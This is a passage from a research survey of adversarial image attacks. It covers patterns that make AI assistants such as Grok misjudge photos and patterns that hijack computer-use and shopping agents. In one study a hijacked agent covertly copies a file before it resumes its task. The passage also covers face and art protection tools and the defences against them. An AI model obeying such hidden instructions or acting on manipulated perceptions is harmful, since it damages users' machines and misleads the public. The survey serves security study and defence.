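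Query attacks are also harder on a real platform. Apruzzese and colleagues report that Facebook's spam detection had four layers. The first layers were meant to stop attacks that rely on many attempts, and the system did not return its verdict immediately.

This evidence does not rule out gradient attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by conceding that "maybe real attackers do compute gradients" and that nobody can prove it yet. Later papers often repeat their finding without adding to it. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the finding as the evidence that intruders on computer networks do not use gradients.

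The best-documented counterexample is a transfer attack, of the kind researchers study, on the email security company Proofpoint. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) recounts how attackers used leaked information to train a surrogate of the company's detector, then used white-box methods on the surrogate to design messages that the real detector would miss. However, the case comes from a list, kept by the research organisation MITRE, that mixes real incidents with security tests. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that academics carried out some of the supposedly real attacks, without malice. The Proofpoint case therefore shows that the method can work on a commercial product, but it is poor evidence that criminals have adopted it.

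Whether attackers compute gradients may also matter less than the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds that an attacker could run much the same search with random changes instead of gradients. Square Attack does this with pictures.

### When a person must not notice

Gilmer and colleagues give the main reply to their own criticism. They say many attackers would benefit from a less noticeable change even if they don't strictly need one, because they could deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone noticed. On a fake celebrity profile, for example, visible dots may get the photo past a filter, but they also make followers suspicious, and at ZeroFOX they drew the engineers' attention.

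Attackers have much more need to hide their changes when the person looking at the picture is the victim. In the image-scaling attack on Google's assistants, the user had to upload the picture and would probably not have done so if the hidden instructions had been readable. Someone who wants to frame another person with a false match to a banned picture needs a file that the victim will accept as harmless. Someone who alters a news photo so that an AI assistant's wrong description makes a false claim more credible needs readers to believe that the photo is genuine.

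The advertisers on Baidu Tieba faced none of these problems, so their methods are weak evidence of what such attackers would do. Attacks on unsuspecting people would also be harder to find. Yuan and colleagues could search for contact details and explicit images, but a picture meant to deceive its viewer may contain nothing that looks out of place, and victims who don't notice the attack have no reason to report it.

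## What changes when an AI explains the picture or acts on it?

On X, anyone who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the platform's AI assistant, usually answers publicly within seconds. *@Grok Is This True?* counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a similar assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied a 10% sample of such requests from January and February 2026. About 5% of the answered requests were about whether a picture or video was authentic, which suggests roughly 15,000 of them in two months. Grok's answer is often the only check available, since 3.3% of the questioned posts displayed a correction from Community Notes, the platform's volunteer fact-checking system. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so readers often have to take the verdict on trust.

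That trust gives an attacker a reason to keep a pattern invisible. Gilmer and colleagues looked for such a reason in 2018 but found no compelling example.

### How a pattern changes the answer

The language part of a typical vision-language model writes its answer from the words of the question and the numbers an image encoder computes from the picture. It doesn't receive the pixels. If those numbers fit a different picture, the answer will tend to fit that picture too.

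The attacker can also alter a picture so that an encoder matches it to a chosen phrase. Encoders such as CLIP learned from captioned pictures to give a picture and a fitting phrase similar embeddings. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with a photo of the moon landing at (1, 0) and the phrase "fake news" at (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0. If an attack pattern moves the photo's embedding to (0.6, 0.8), its similarity to the phrase rises to 0.8, though a person still sees an astronaut on the Moon.

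Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used this method against commercial models. Their attack solves

maximise Σ Sim(f(x), f(target)) such that ‖x − source‖∞ ≤ ε

where each f is a public CLIP encoder, Sim is the cosine similarity, and the condition enforces the budget. They ran projected gradient descent for 15,000 steps, usually with a budget of 8/255. They deliberately used no new technique, because they wanted to know what an attacker could do with basic methods.

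### Laundering AI authority

A false claim is more credible when it comes from a trusted assistant than from an unknown account. In what Zhang and colleagues call "AI authority laundering", an attacker alters a picture so that the assistant, answering as it normally would, states the attacker's claim as its own finding.

An attacker can exploit two kinds of authority that a model may have. A model has epistemic authority when people believe its output. It has compliance authority when people or platforms take the fact that it processed a picture as a sign that the picture is acceptable. In both cases, the attack depends on the model's good reputation, because an attacker gains little from the endorsement of a model known to give false answers.

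Zhang and colleagues plan their attacks by imagining an attacker with complete control over what the model perceives. This "perception oracle" shows people one picture and the model another, and sometimes also chooses the question. The model then answers truthfully about the picture it received.

Even this attacker can't make the model give every answer they want. Suppose the attacker wants Grok to announce that Elon Musk has died. If the question is "who died today?", no picture makes "Elon Musk" a truthful answer, and a model with access to current news can check that there are no reports of his death. But an attacker who controls the question can ask "who is it?" about a picture that people see as a headline saying a famous billionaire has died, and that the model receives as a photo of Musk. Grok answers "Elon Musk", which is correct for the photo but false as an answer about the headline.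 This is practical on X, where an attacker can post the picture and ask Grok about it in public.

Real attack patterns give less control than the imagined attacker has, so a real attacker can achieve no more than the imagined one by getting a model to answer truthfully about the wrong picture. This limit does not apply to patterns that force a model to write a particular text, which researchers have used against agents.

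### Real events judged fake

Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented events towards the phrase "fake news". The events included the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks, the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the selection of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz-Birkenau. They asked each of six models about each photo five times, so each percentage is based on 40 answers.

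| Model | Answers that judged the event fake |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |

Seven of the eight photos fooled every model at least once in five tries. That matters because an attacker can test several versions in private and post the one that works best.

The researchers chose the photos and the target phrase by hand, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, decided which answers counted as successes. The researchers give no results for the unaltered photos, so it is unclear how often the models would have called these events fake anyway, though the rate is probably low for such famous photos.

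It is also unclear how much the phrase "fake news" contributed. Some of the patterns leave visible noise. When Zhang and colleagues showed models an original and its altered version and asked which was manipulated, the models picked the right one. A model that calls a noisy photo fake may be reacting partly to the noise. In the moon landing example, ChatGPT answered that the image "appears altered / synthetic". This was true of the file, but the question was about the event. Repeating the test with equally strong patterns aimed at a neutral phrase would show how much the noise matters.

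Alternatively, the models may be reading traces of the phrase. In a separate demonstration, the researchers started from random noise and altered it to match the text "Elon Musk is smoking" more closely. The result contained a figure resembling Musk and legible pieces of the words "Elon", "is" and "smoke". If the altered historical photos contain faint pieces of the word "fake", the pattern works partly by adding the answer to the picture as text.

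### One celebrity mistaken for another

In a larger test, Zhang and colleagues took photos of ten public figures and altered each one towards each of the other nine, which gave 90 pictures. They asked four models who was in each picture. They left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had refused to identify people.

| Model | Named the chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
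| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |

Hiding someone's identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one, just as other untargeted attacks are easier than targeted ones. The last column may also include some people a model would not have recognised in the original photo.

Swaps within the same gender worked about half the time, but making a model mistake a man for a particular woman worked only 23% of the time. The test included only ten people, so differences in pose or camera angle could explain much of this gap. The limit on how much each pixel could change had a clearer effect. When it was halved to 4/255, the models almost never named the chosen person.

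Looking the picture up online may not correct an AI assistant's mistake. Google's reverse image search recognised a photo of Donald Trump, but returned results about Elon Musk for a version altered to make AI systems identify it as Musk. An assistant that runs such a search could therefore find results that seem to confirm its error.

Altered pictures also got past several content filters and image generators that had blocked the originals.

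### Text in the picture, and answers that say too much

Patterns work less well on pictures with prominent text, probably because current models are good at reading. In one test, Zhang and colleagues altered a photo of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, so that models would mistake it for a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models said in all five tries that it was safe to take during pregnancy. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised the drug and gave a warning. But the attack needed a budget of 32/255, which is four times the usual one and the same as in the first experiment that fooled people who had little time to look.

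Altering only the photo in a screenshot of a news article failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot, including the text, often made models name the wrong person, but the result could depend on the user's question. The attack failed when the question directed the model to the text, for example by asking what the article said about the person.

A long answer can also reveal the attack. The researchers altered a photo of Tylenol, a common painkiller, to make it look like Roaccutane to an AI, and asked Grok whether the drug was safe during pregnancy. Grok said no, but also explained the risks of Roaccutane by name, which could alert anyone holding a box of Tylenol. When asked for a single sentence, Grok still gave the false warning but left out the explanation. An attacker can request a short answer only if they write the question themselves rather than wait for other users to ask.

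These tests measured the models' answers but not whether people believed them. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an earlier experiment with readers, found that people believed true headlines less after ChatGPT had wrongly called them false. A false verdict about a photo would plausibly persuade some readers too, but the experiment does not show how many would notice the added pattern first. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attentive users could spot some of their patterns, especially in high-resolution pictures, but note that an attacker may only need to fool some of the audience.

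They reported their findings to xAI, Grok's developer, in February 2026 and received no reply.

### Why training a model to refuse does not help

Safety training teaches a model which requests to refuse, but its effect depends on what the model takes the picture to show. Suppose a model has learned to warn people about death caps, which are highly poisonous mushrooms. Someone posts a photo of death caps, altered so that the model sees edible oyster mushrooms, and recommends them for soup. When another user asks whether this is a good idea, the model has no reason to refuse, because for oyster mushrooms the honest answer is yes. Zhang and colleagues got this answer from Grok. More safety training could make the model warn more reliably about death caps it recognises, but it would not help the model recognise these ones.

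Refusals can still help if they don't depend on what the picture shows, since a model that never names people in photos can't name the wrong person. But the models did not refuse consistently. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to say who appeared in an altered article about a drug arrest. When the article instead reported the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, both named Elon Musk in every attempt, even though the headline named Ahn. The researchers suggest that the earlier refusals had more to do with the criminal accusation than with a rule against naming people.

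Pictures can also contain hidden instructions. In Trail of Bits' image-scaling attack, the assistant read the hidden text correctly but obeyed it even though it didn't come from the user. Developers can try to train models to ignore commands they find in pictures, but this wouldn't help when a model mistakes a photo of death caps for oyster mushrooms, because the photo contains no command.

Patterns that make a model misrecognise a picture transfer fairly consistently to hidden models, according to Zhang and colleagues, but patterns that carry instructions or are meant to break safety rules transfer unreliably. One likely reason is that many models represent objects such as a dog or a watch in similar ways. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy altered a photo of a panda so that AI would see a dog, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described a dog.

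### Pictures that take over a computer

A computer-use agent is a program that operates a computer for its user. It takes a screenshot and gives it to a vision-language model, which writes the next step as text. Ordinary software called a parser extracts a command from that text, and the computer carries it out. The agent then repeats the process with a new screenshot. Anyone who can place a picture on the screen, for instance in a social media post, can therefore supply part of the model's input.

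In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with such a picture. They used Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment, and agents built on Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision models. The altered area covered about a seventh of the screen and was either part of the desktop wallpaper or a picture in a post on the social network Bluesky. The budget was 25/255, with weaker changes towards the edges of the wallpaper patch.

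The pattern had to make the model write a short program chosen by the attacker, whatever the user had asked for. One program flooded the computer with junk data, and the other opened a pornographic website. The paper's abstract also mentions stealing private data, which the experiments did not include.

A pattern made for one user request and one screen always worked on that pair. It often worked with other requests, but never on a different screen. The team therefore made patterns using 12 requests and 12 screens, much as expectation over transformation uses many distortions. The new patterns worked every time on new requests and new screens when the model always chose its most likely next token. When it chose tokens more randomly, as chatbots often do, they worked 75% to 90% of the time.

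The patterns were less reliable when other parts of the agent changed. These agents use a screen parser, separate software that marks the buttons and text in each screenshot before the model receives it. With a different screen parser, success ranged from 40% to 98%, again with the model choosing the most likely tokens. In another test, the agent first had to open a browser and find the social network by itself, so its input also included a record of those steps. On new screens, the patterns worked 67% of the time for the junk data and 42% for the website.

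The team made one pattern for three Llama models together. It worked on all three more than 90% of the time, but never on a fourth model from the same family.

The length of the target program may be part of the reason. The shorter program has 33 tokens, and the model has to produce all of them exactly. The search stopped only when each token had a probability of at least 99%, which gives a chance of at least

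0.99³³ ≈ 72%

that the whole program comes out right when the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If a different model gave each token a probability of 80%, the chance would be 0.8³³, or less than 0.1%. A wrong description of a photo can use many different wordings and still mislead someone, but a program with a wrong token may not run.

Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a very low success rate could be dangerous. If hundreds of millions of people used such agents, one success in a million would still affect hundreds of computers. They also suggest that a hijacked agent could repost the picture and spread the attack to other agents, but they did not test this. Both scenarios require many people to use agents with a model that the attacker has prepared for. In these experiments, the success rate on a model the attacker had not prepared for was zero, and there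 is no evidence that it would reach one in a million in practice.

### What fails between seeing and acting

The success rates in that study measure how often the model wrote the exact program, but do not directly measure what happened to the computer afterwards. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed the attack through to its effects.

In their September 2026 study, an agent worked on a harmless task, such as using the terminal (the window where a user types commands) to write a short note, and visited a web page containing an altered picture of 700 by 500 pixels. The attacker's goals included copying a private key, changing a settings file and deleting a folder. The team combined 15 such goals with two web pages and four harmless tasks, and ran all 120 combinations on each of five open models. They used their own pages and isolated virtual machines, and made each pattern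 with full access to the model under attack.

| Model | Wrote the target text | Parser accepted the action | Intended harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS wrote the attacker's text every time, but the attack never caused the intended harm, so the first column can be very misleading. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 successful attacks, so the overall success rate of 20.3% depends heavily on which models the team included.

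The agents failed in different ways. Aguvis often wrote explanations or incomplete commands that the parser could not use. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page without acting. The two Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task. UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places or repeated the same actions. Actions that the parser accepted could still fail because the wrong window was active or the steps came in the wrong order.

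The drop from 84.5% to 47.0% can't be entirely due to strict parsing, and some of it probably happened before the parser was involved. Liu and colleagues made the patterns on stored screenshots, but in the live test a browser displayed the picture and could crop it, compress it or shift the layout. In some failed cases, the model had written the target text for the stored screenshot but produced only a stray click in the live run.

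In a separate check, the pattern produced the target text in 11 of 12 tries when it was at the exact position on the page the team had made it for. It failed in all 96 tries across eight nearby positions. An attacker would therefore need to know where the picture will appear on the user's screen, or make a pattern that works in many positions.

The tasks may also have made the attack easier, because all four required the agent to open a terminal. An agent booking a hotel would have to stray much further from its task to run a command.

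Even so, 122 attacks had real effects on the test machines. In one, the agent opened a terminal, copied the file the attacker wanted, and then returned to installing the software its user had asked for. A user who checked only that the software was installed would not have noticed the attack.

### Clicks and purchases

An attacker can sometimes succeed by changing which routine action the agent takes. A dishonest seller, for example, only needs a shopping agent to click on one product instead of another.

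Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, altered a single product or profile picture and counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked on the attacker's item. By this standard, the best earlier attack they tested succeeded 17.4% of the time on average. A major reason is that many agents number the items on a page and the model answers with a number, but an item's number can change. Suppose the attacker's watch is item 3 when the attacker makes the pattern, but item 7 when the user visits. If the pattern makes the model answer "click 3", the agent clicks on a competitor's watch.

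The team's own attack rearranged the page many times during the search and updated the target number each time. It also targeted only the few words of the model's answer that the parser uses. With a budget of 16/255, its average success rate was 91.9% over 2,250 tasks. On the 1,710 tasks based on public websites, one of the two agents tested clicked on the attacker's item 90.0% of the time and completed the resulting purchase, booking or choice of provider 86.9% of the time.

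The team measured these rates on the same page layouts it had used to make the patterns, so they are probably higher than an attacker could expect on a page that keeps changing. The attack also used full access to open models, several of them from 2023 and 2024. Success was lowest, at 69% to 80%, on home-service websites, which often use smaller pictures.

Other agents specify where to click with coordinates, which the model writes digit by digit. If each axis runs from 0 to 1,000, changing 950 to 850 moves the click by a tenth of the screen, while changing it to 951 hardly moves it. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) designed patterns that mainly target the digits that move the click furthest. On two open models, 73% and 75% of clicks missed the correct button or field, and 45% and 63% landed on one the attacker had chosen. These attacks altered the whole screenshot, which someone who controls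 only one picture on a page can't do.

Commercial agents are harder to attack this way because their models are hidden, but a pattern that changes what a product appears to be can rely on the same transfer between models as the altered photos of celebrities. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) argues that pixel patterns need full access to the model and so can't be used on closed commercial systems. That claim is too broad, although it fits the failure of Aichberger and colleagues' pattern on a fourth Llama model.

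Zhang and colleagues showed this with shopping advice. Every model they tested recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one. After they altered the picture of the cheaper watch to resemble a Rolex, every model recommended that watch instead. They also gave ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, a screenshot of Amazon search results in which one picture, of a watch made of candy, had been altered to resemble an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium". This was a single example, and Atlas only gave advice, but Han and colleagues' results suggest that it would probably have bought the watch if a user had let it.

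## Can the same patterns protect people who post pictures?

Someone who posts a photo can add an attack pattern to stop other people's software from using it. The target is a face-search engine, an image editor, or an AI model that works out where the photo was taken. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* calls the person who posts the photo the "protector" and the operator of the unwanted software the "adversary", which reverses the usual roles.

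People protecting their photos have a harder task than most attackers. They can rarely inspect the software that will process their photo, so they depend on the pattern transferring from other software. They also get only one try, because they can't change the pattern once someone has copied the photo.

### Hiding a face from a search engine

A face-search company collects named photos from the web and computes an embedding for each face. When a customer submits a new photo, the software finds the closest stored embedding and returns the name attached to it. Cloaking tools alter a person's photos before the person posts them, so that the company stores embeddings far from those of the person's unaltered photos.

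Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and Alice's face normally gave about (1, 0). Cloaking moves the embeddings of her posted photos to (0, 1), and a photo of Bob is at (0.5, 0.4). A street camera takes an unaltered picture of Alice, which gives (0.9, 0.1). That embedding is 1.27 away from Alice's cloaked photos but only 0.5 from Bob's, so the software identifies her as Bob.

Cloaking is a form of poisoning, because the pattern is in the examples the system learns from, not in the photo it has to identify. Cloaking tools still compute the pattern the usual way, on surrogate models.

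The best-known cloaking tools are Fawkes, which University of Chicago researchers released in 2020, and LowKey, from 2021. The makers of Fawkes described it as "100% effective" against face recognition from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues tested both tools on photos of 530 celebrities. A standard recognition model misidentified people 8% of the time when their photos were uncloaked and 55% to 77% of the time when all their photos were cloaked.

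A single unprotected photo can undo much of this protection. If a friend posts an ordinary picture of Alice at (1, 0), the street camera's picture is only 0.14 away from it, so the software labels the camera's picture "Alice".

### Spoiling the training of an image generator

Someone can fine-tune an image generator (train it a little further) on a few of an artist's pictures so that it produces new ones in that artist's style. Glaze, a tool for artists, alters artwork so that the generator's encoder associates it with a different style. Nightshade is designed to make generators connect words with the wrong pictures. Using either tool is also a form of poisoning.

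Artists may accept stronger patterns than people who post family photos. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, found that artists were willing to make fairly large changes to their work. More than 80% said they had already used more disruptive methods, such as watermarks or lower resolution.

DreamBooth, another fine-tuning method, can teach a generator to depict a particular person from four to eight photos. In *MetaCloak-JPEG* (April 2026), Fardin, Alam and colleagues presented a pattern meant to spoil this training even after a platform has compressed the photos. JPEG's rounding normally leaves the search for a pattern no gradient to follow, so their program compresses the photo with real rounding but computes the gradient as if the rounding had changed nothing. They call this the first work of its kind, although Liu, Zhou and colleagues had used a similar trick in 2023 for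 their attack on Facebook.

Their headline result is a "JPEG survival rate" of 91.3%, against about 35% without the method. This is not the share of photos that stay protected. It is

√( cos(δ, δ′) · min(1, ‖δ′‖ / ‖δ‖) )

where δ is the pattern before compression and δ′ is what remains afterwards. The square root makes the result look better than it is, because the number under the root is only about 0.83.

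To estimate how well their pattern protects photos, Fardin and colleagues measured how badly a generator reconstructed the protected photos after noise was added. By this measure, their pattern beat PhotoGuard, an older tool, at all nine compression levels. But they used only four photos of faces and did not check whether DreamBooth could still produce deepfakes from them. The measure also looks noisy, since PhotoGuard's photos scored worse than unprotected ones at five of the nine levels. The paper contains the instruction "Fill the table with exact numbers from Cell 11 output" below the results, so the figures may not be final. The idea is plausible, but there is no good evidence yet that it protects anyone.

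### Disrupting an image editor

PhotoGuard, from 2023, "immunises" a picture against AI editing. Many editors first encode a photo as a smaller list of numbers, then change those numbers to follow the user's instruction and turn the result back into a picture. The simpler version of PhotoGuard solves

maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖

where E is the encoder, so that the editor starts from the wrong numbers. A slower version runs the whole editor during the search and pushes its output towards a chosen picture, such as a completely black one. Both are ordinary input attacks, because the editor's weights stay the same.

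Filters against location guessing also target a model that has already been trained. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* lists two, GeoShield and ReasonBreak, which disrupt how a vision-language model encodes and reasons about a photo. The survey found that most tools against AI editing had been tested only in laboratories or in one-off studies with people, and that none had evidence of sustained use.

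PhotoGuard needs access to the editor, and its patterns work poorly on other editors. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) computed PhotoGuard patterns on an open editor and then submitted the photos to three commercial ones. The edit failed for 7.4% of photos on OpenAI's GPT-Image, 10.8% on Google's Gemini and 2.0% on xAI's Grok. Even TDAE, a method designed to work across editors, reached 14.2% at best. Some of these edits might have failed on the original photos too, but *MIRAGE* gives no failure rates for those.

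### Making the editor refuse

Commercial editors check each photo for banned content before they edit it. Nasery and colleagues' own method, MIRAGE, alters a harmless photo so that it fails this check. It searches for the alteration in nearly the same way as Zhang and colleagues did to get banned pictures past content filters, but it moves the photo's embeddings towards those of banned pictures and phrases. It uses eight surrogates, mostly public encoders such as CLIP, and usually a budget of 16/255. The search also compares small pieces of the photo at full resolution, which matters for large pictures. Protecting one photo of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes about 15 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor.

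If the photo fails the check, the editor refuses whatever the user asks for, so the protector doesn't need to guess the instruction.

In June 2026, Nasery and colleagues tested 148 photos protected with MIRAGE. GPT-Image refused to edit any of them, while Grok refused 94.0% and Gemini 88.5%. MIRAGE did much better than PhotoGuard, though the comparison is somewhat uneven because MIRAGE used eight surrogates and 5,000 search steps, while PhotoGuard used one surrogate and 200 steps. The gap in results is so large that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

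They then tried to remove the protection from 48 of the photos, all of people. The table shows how often each editor still refused.

| What happens to the protected photo first | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG compression at quality 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shrinking to half size | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conversion to shades of grey | 89.6% | 77.1% | 85.4% |
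| Simulated social media crop | 73.0% | 77.0% | 75.0% |
| Cleaning with an open image editor | 56.2% | 64.6% | 78.0% |
| A counter-pattern computed on four public encoders | 8.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

The social media crop cuts a square around the person, adjusts the contrast and sharpens the picture. Nasery and colleagues found that it produced the worst result of any simple edit, with 35 refusals out of 48 on GPT-Image. A platform could make such changes to a preview even if no one was trying to defeat the protection.

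Someone who knows how MIRAGE works can weaken its protection far more. The counter-pattern in the last row pushes the photo's embedding away from the banned content, and at least 89% of photos then passed the check. But the counter-pattern degraded some pictures. GPT-Image's edits often no longer looked like the same person, and if those cases count as protected, the protection rate for GPT-Image rises from 8.3% to 47.9%. Anyone can also avoid the check by running an open editor on their own computer. Nasery and colleagues combined MIRAGE with PhotoGuard to protect photos against one such editor, but they show only a few examples.

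The pattern also has to be fairly strong. The editors refused 75% to 90% of the 48 photos when the pattern could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, but only 17% to 50% when the limit was 4/255. Higher limits can make the changes visible.

MIRAGE has another possible drawback, because it makes image editors mistake the photo for sexually explicit content. Nasery and colleagues chose this target because it worked best overall. When they targeted violence instead, Gemini refused only 27.1% of the photos. If a social network's filter makes the same mistake, it could block a harmless family photo or penalise the person who posted it. The tests cover only image editors, so the size of this risk is unknown.

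The protection also depends on a weakness that the editors' developers may fix. Nasery and colleagues argue that companies will tolerate some wrong refusals because producing harmful pictures is worse for them. But in their tests, MIRAGE's success against Grok changed considerably between early and mid-June.

### The person who posts has to move first

The pattern in a posted picture can't change, so face recognition software may later improve enough to defeat it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe face cloaking as a game played in rounds. In each round, people post photos with the best pattern available, and a face recognition company adds them to its collection. Suppose that in 2030 the company finds a model that the patterns of 2026 don't fool. The company can then identify people from their 2026 photos and ignore everything they have posted since.

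A better pattern in 2030 would not help people who have already posted their pictures, because faces change slowly and software that has learned a person's face at 20 can still recognise it at 30. The pattern therefore has to fool every model that anyone builds for years, while a face recognition company needs only one model that works. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can't be an arms race between the two sides. With content filters, the attacker has the advantage, because the platform chooses its filter first and the attacker can adapt to it.

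The company doesn't have to wait, because cloaking tools are public. It can run them on photos of known people and train its model to give the cloaked and original versions similar embeddings. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this, people who had used Fawkes or LowKey were no harder to identify than anyone else. They also trained a detector that recognised cloaked photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so a company could discard those photos and keep any unprotected ones.

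Models trained without any knowledge of the tools could also defeat them. An updated version of Fawkes from April 2021 fooled the model it was designed for every time, but failed against a newer one called MagFace. LowKey fooled MagFace but not a version of CLIP adapted to faces. MagFace had come out a month before the Fawkes update, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey, so these results are better evidence that the patterns transfer poorly between existing models than that future models will defeat them. The Fawkes update also did little for people whose older photos had the original pattern. When half of a person's photos had the original pattern and half had the new one, the model that the update was designed to fool had an error rate of only 6%.

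#### Cleaning the picture

The same objection applies to artwork. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, with pictures by ten artists. They fine-tuned a generator on 18 protected pictures per artist and asked people to compare its output with that of a generator trained on unprotected pictures. People would prefer the output from protected pictures about half the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

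Hönig and colleagues found that the most effective countermeasure was simply to add random noise to the protected pictures, then run them through a public program that enlarges and cleans up noisy pictures. For each tool, people then preferred the output from protected pictures more than 40% of the time for the median artist. Even without cleaning, the figure for Glaze was 30%, apparently because the fine-tuning program was different from the one in Glaze's own tests, and artists can't control which program a forger uses.

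Choosing the best of four countermeasures for each picture made the results as good as those from unprotected art, or better. This comparison favours the forger, who gets four tries at each picture, but a real forger could also try all four. The judges were online workers rather than artists, and Glaze's makers had noted that such workers may have little artistic expertise. Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary people are potential customers, so their opinion matters if the worry is lost sales.

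Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) automated the cleaning in *LightShed*. Their program detects a protected picture, estimates the pattern using what it has learned from publicly available examples, and removes it. It detected 99.98% of pictures with Nightshade patterns and raised no false alarms on clean ones. Detection alone might suit an artist if the company then left the picture out of its training data, but removing the pattern lets the company use the picture anyway.

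A forger may not need a special program to remove the protection. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, found that ordinary AI image editors, given a simple text instruction, removed protection in eight case studies covering six methods, and did so better than existing programs designed for the purpose.

#### What the tool makers reply

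The makers of Glaze responded to Hönig and colleagues with version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods in the study. The update helps with new pictures but not with copies that someone has already saved, and a forger can look for a way around it too. Similarly, BGR reports that in early 2021 the makers of Fawkes found signs that Microsoft had trained its face recognition against the tool, and quickly updated Fawkes.

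Emily Wenger, one of the creators of Fawkes, defended such tools on other grounds in a 2021 interview described by the University of Chicago's computer science department. She said there would always be a gap between what the law allows and what people want, and that tools like Fawkes fill it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think only legislation can protect people from face search and warn that a tool can leave its users worse off if they post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

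How much the objection matters depends on who wants the picture. A face-search company can keep photos for years and retrain its models, so cloaking gives little lasting protection against it. MIRAGE could help against a stranger who wants to put someone's photo through Grok on the day it appears, because the stranger may give up after a refusal. These tools make most sense for pictures the owner would have posted anyway.

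## How far can these attacks be defended against?

MIRAGE works only while image editors stay easy to fool, and most attacks on filters and AI assistants likewise depend on their targets staying easy to fool. A developer can defend a model by training it on attack patterns, proving that small patterns can't change its output, or cleaning pictures before the model processes them. A platform can also add checks that don't depend on any single model.

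### Training on attack patterns

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. The developer solves

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ] such that no value in δ exceeds ε

where θ is the model's weights, y is the correct label, L is the loss and E is the average over the training pictures. The inner part is an ordinary attack, usually a few steps of projected gradient descent, that looks for the most damaging pattern within the budget. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. The attack then starts again on the adjusted model.

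The four-pixel classifier shows how this can block an attack but also cause a new error. Its weights are (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4), its score for the violent photo is 0.08, and an attack with a budget of 0.06 lowers that score by 0.084. Suppose training changes the last weight to −0.3. The photo's score rises to 0.13, and the worst attack lowers it by only 0.06 × 1.3 = 0.078, so the label stays "violent". But a harmless photo with the values (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5), which used to score −0.04, now scores 0.01, so the classifier wrongly labels it "violent".

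Goodfellow and colleagues reported the first large gain in 2014. They trained a network on a mixture of ordinary and attacked digits, using the fast gradient sign method to make new patterns as the network changed. With a budget of 0.25, the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The training also slightly improved the network's accuracy on ordinary digits.

A stronger attack would probably have fooled the trained network more than 17.9% of the time. Patterns computed on the original network fooled it 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than patterns computed on the trained network itself. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one working from a different network, so the one-step attack was apparently no longer finding the worst patterns. Developers now usually train against attacks with several steps and test with AutoAttack.

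#### The best results so far

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*, which takes its list from RobustBench, classifies 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. It misclassifies about 6 pictures in 100 without any attack, and an attacker can make it misclassify another 18. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 45.8% correctly under a weaker test with the same budget.

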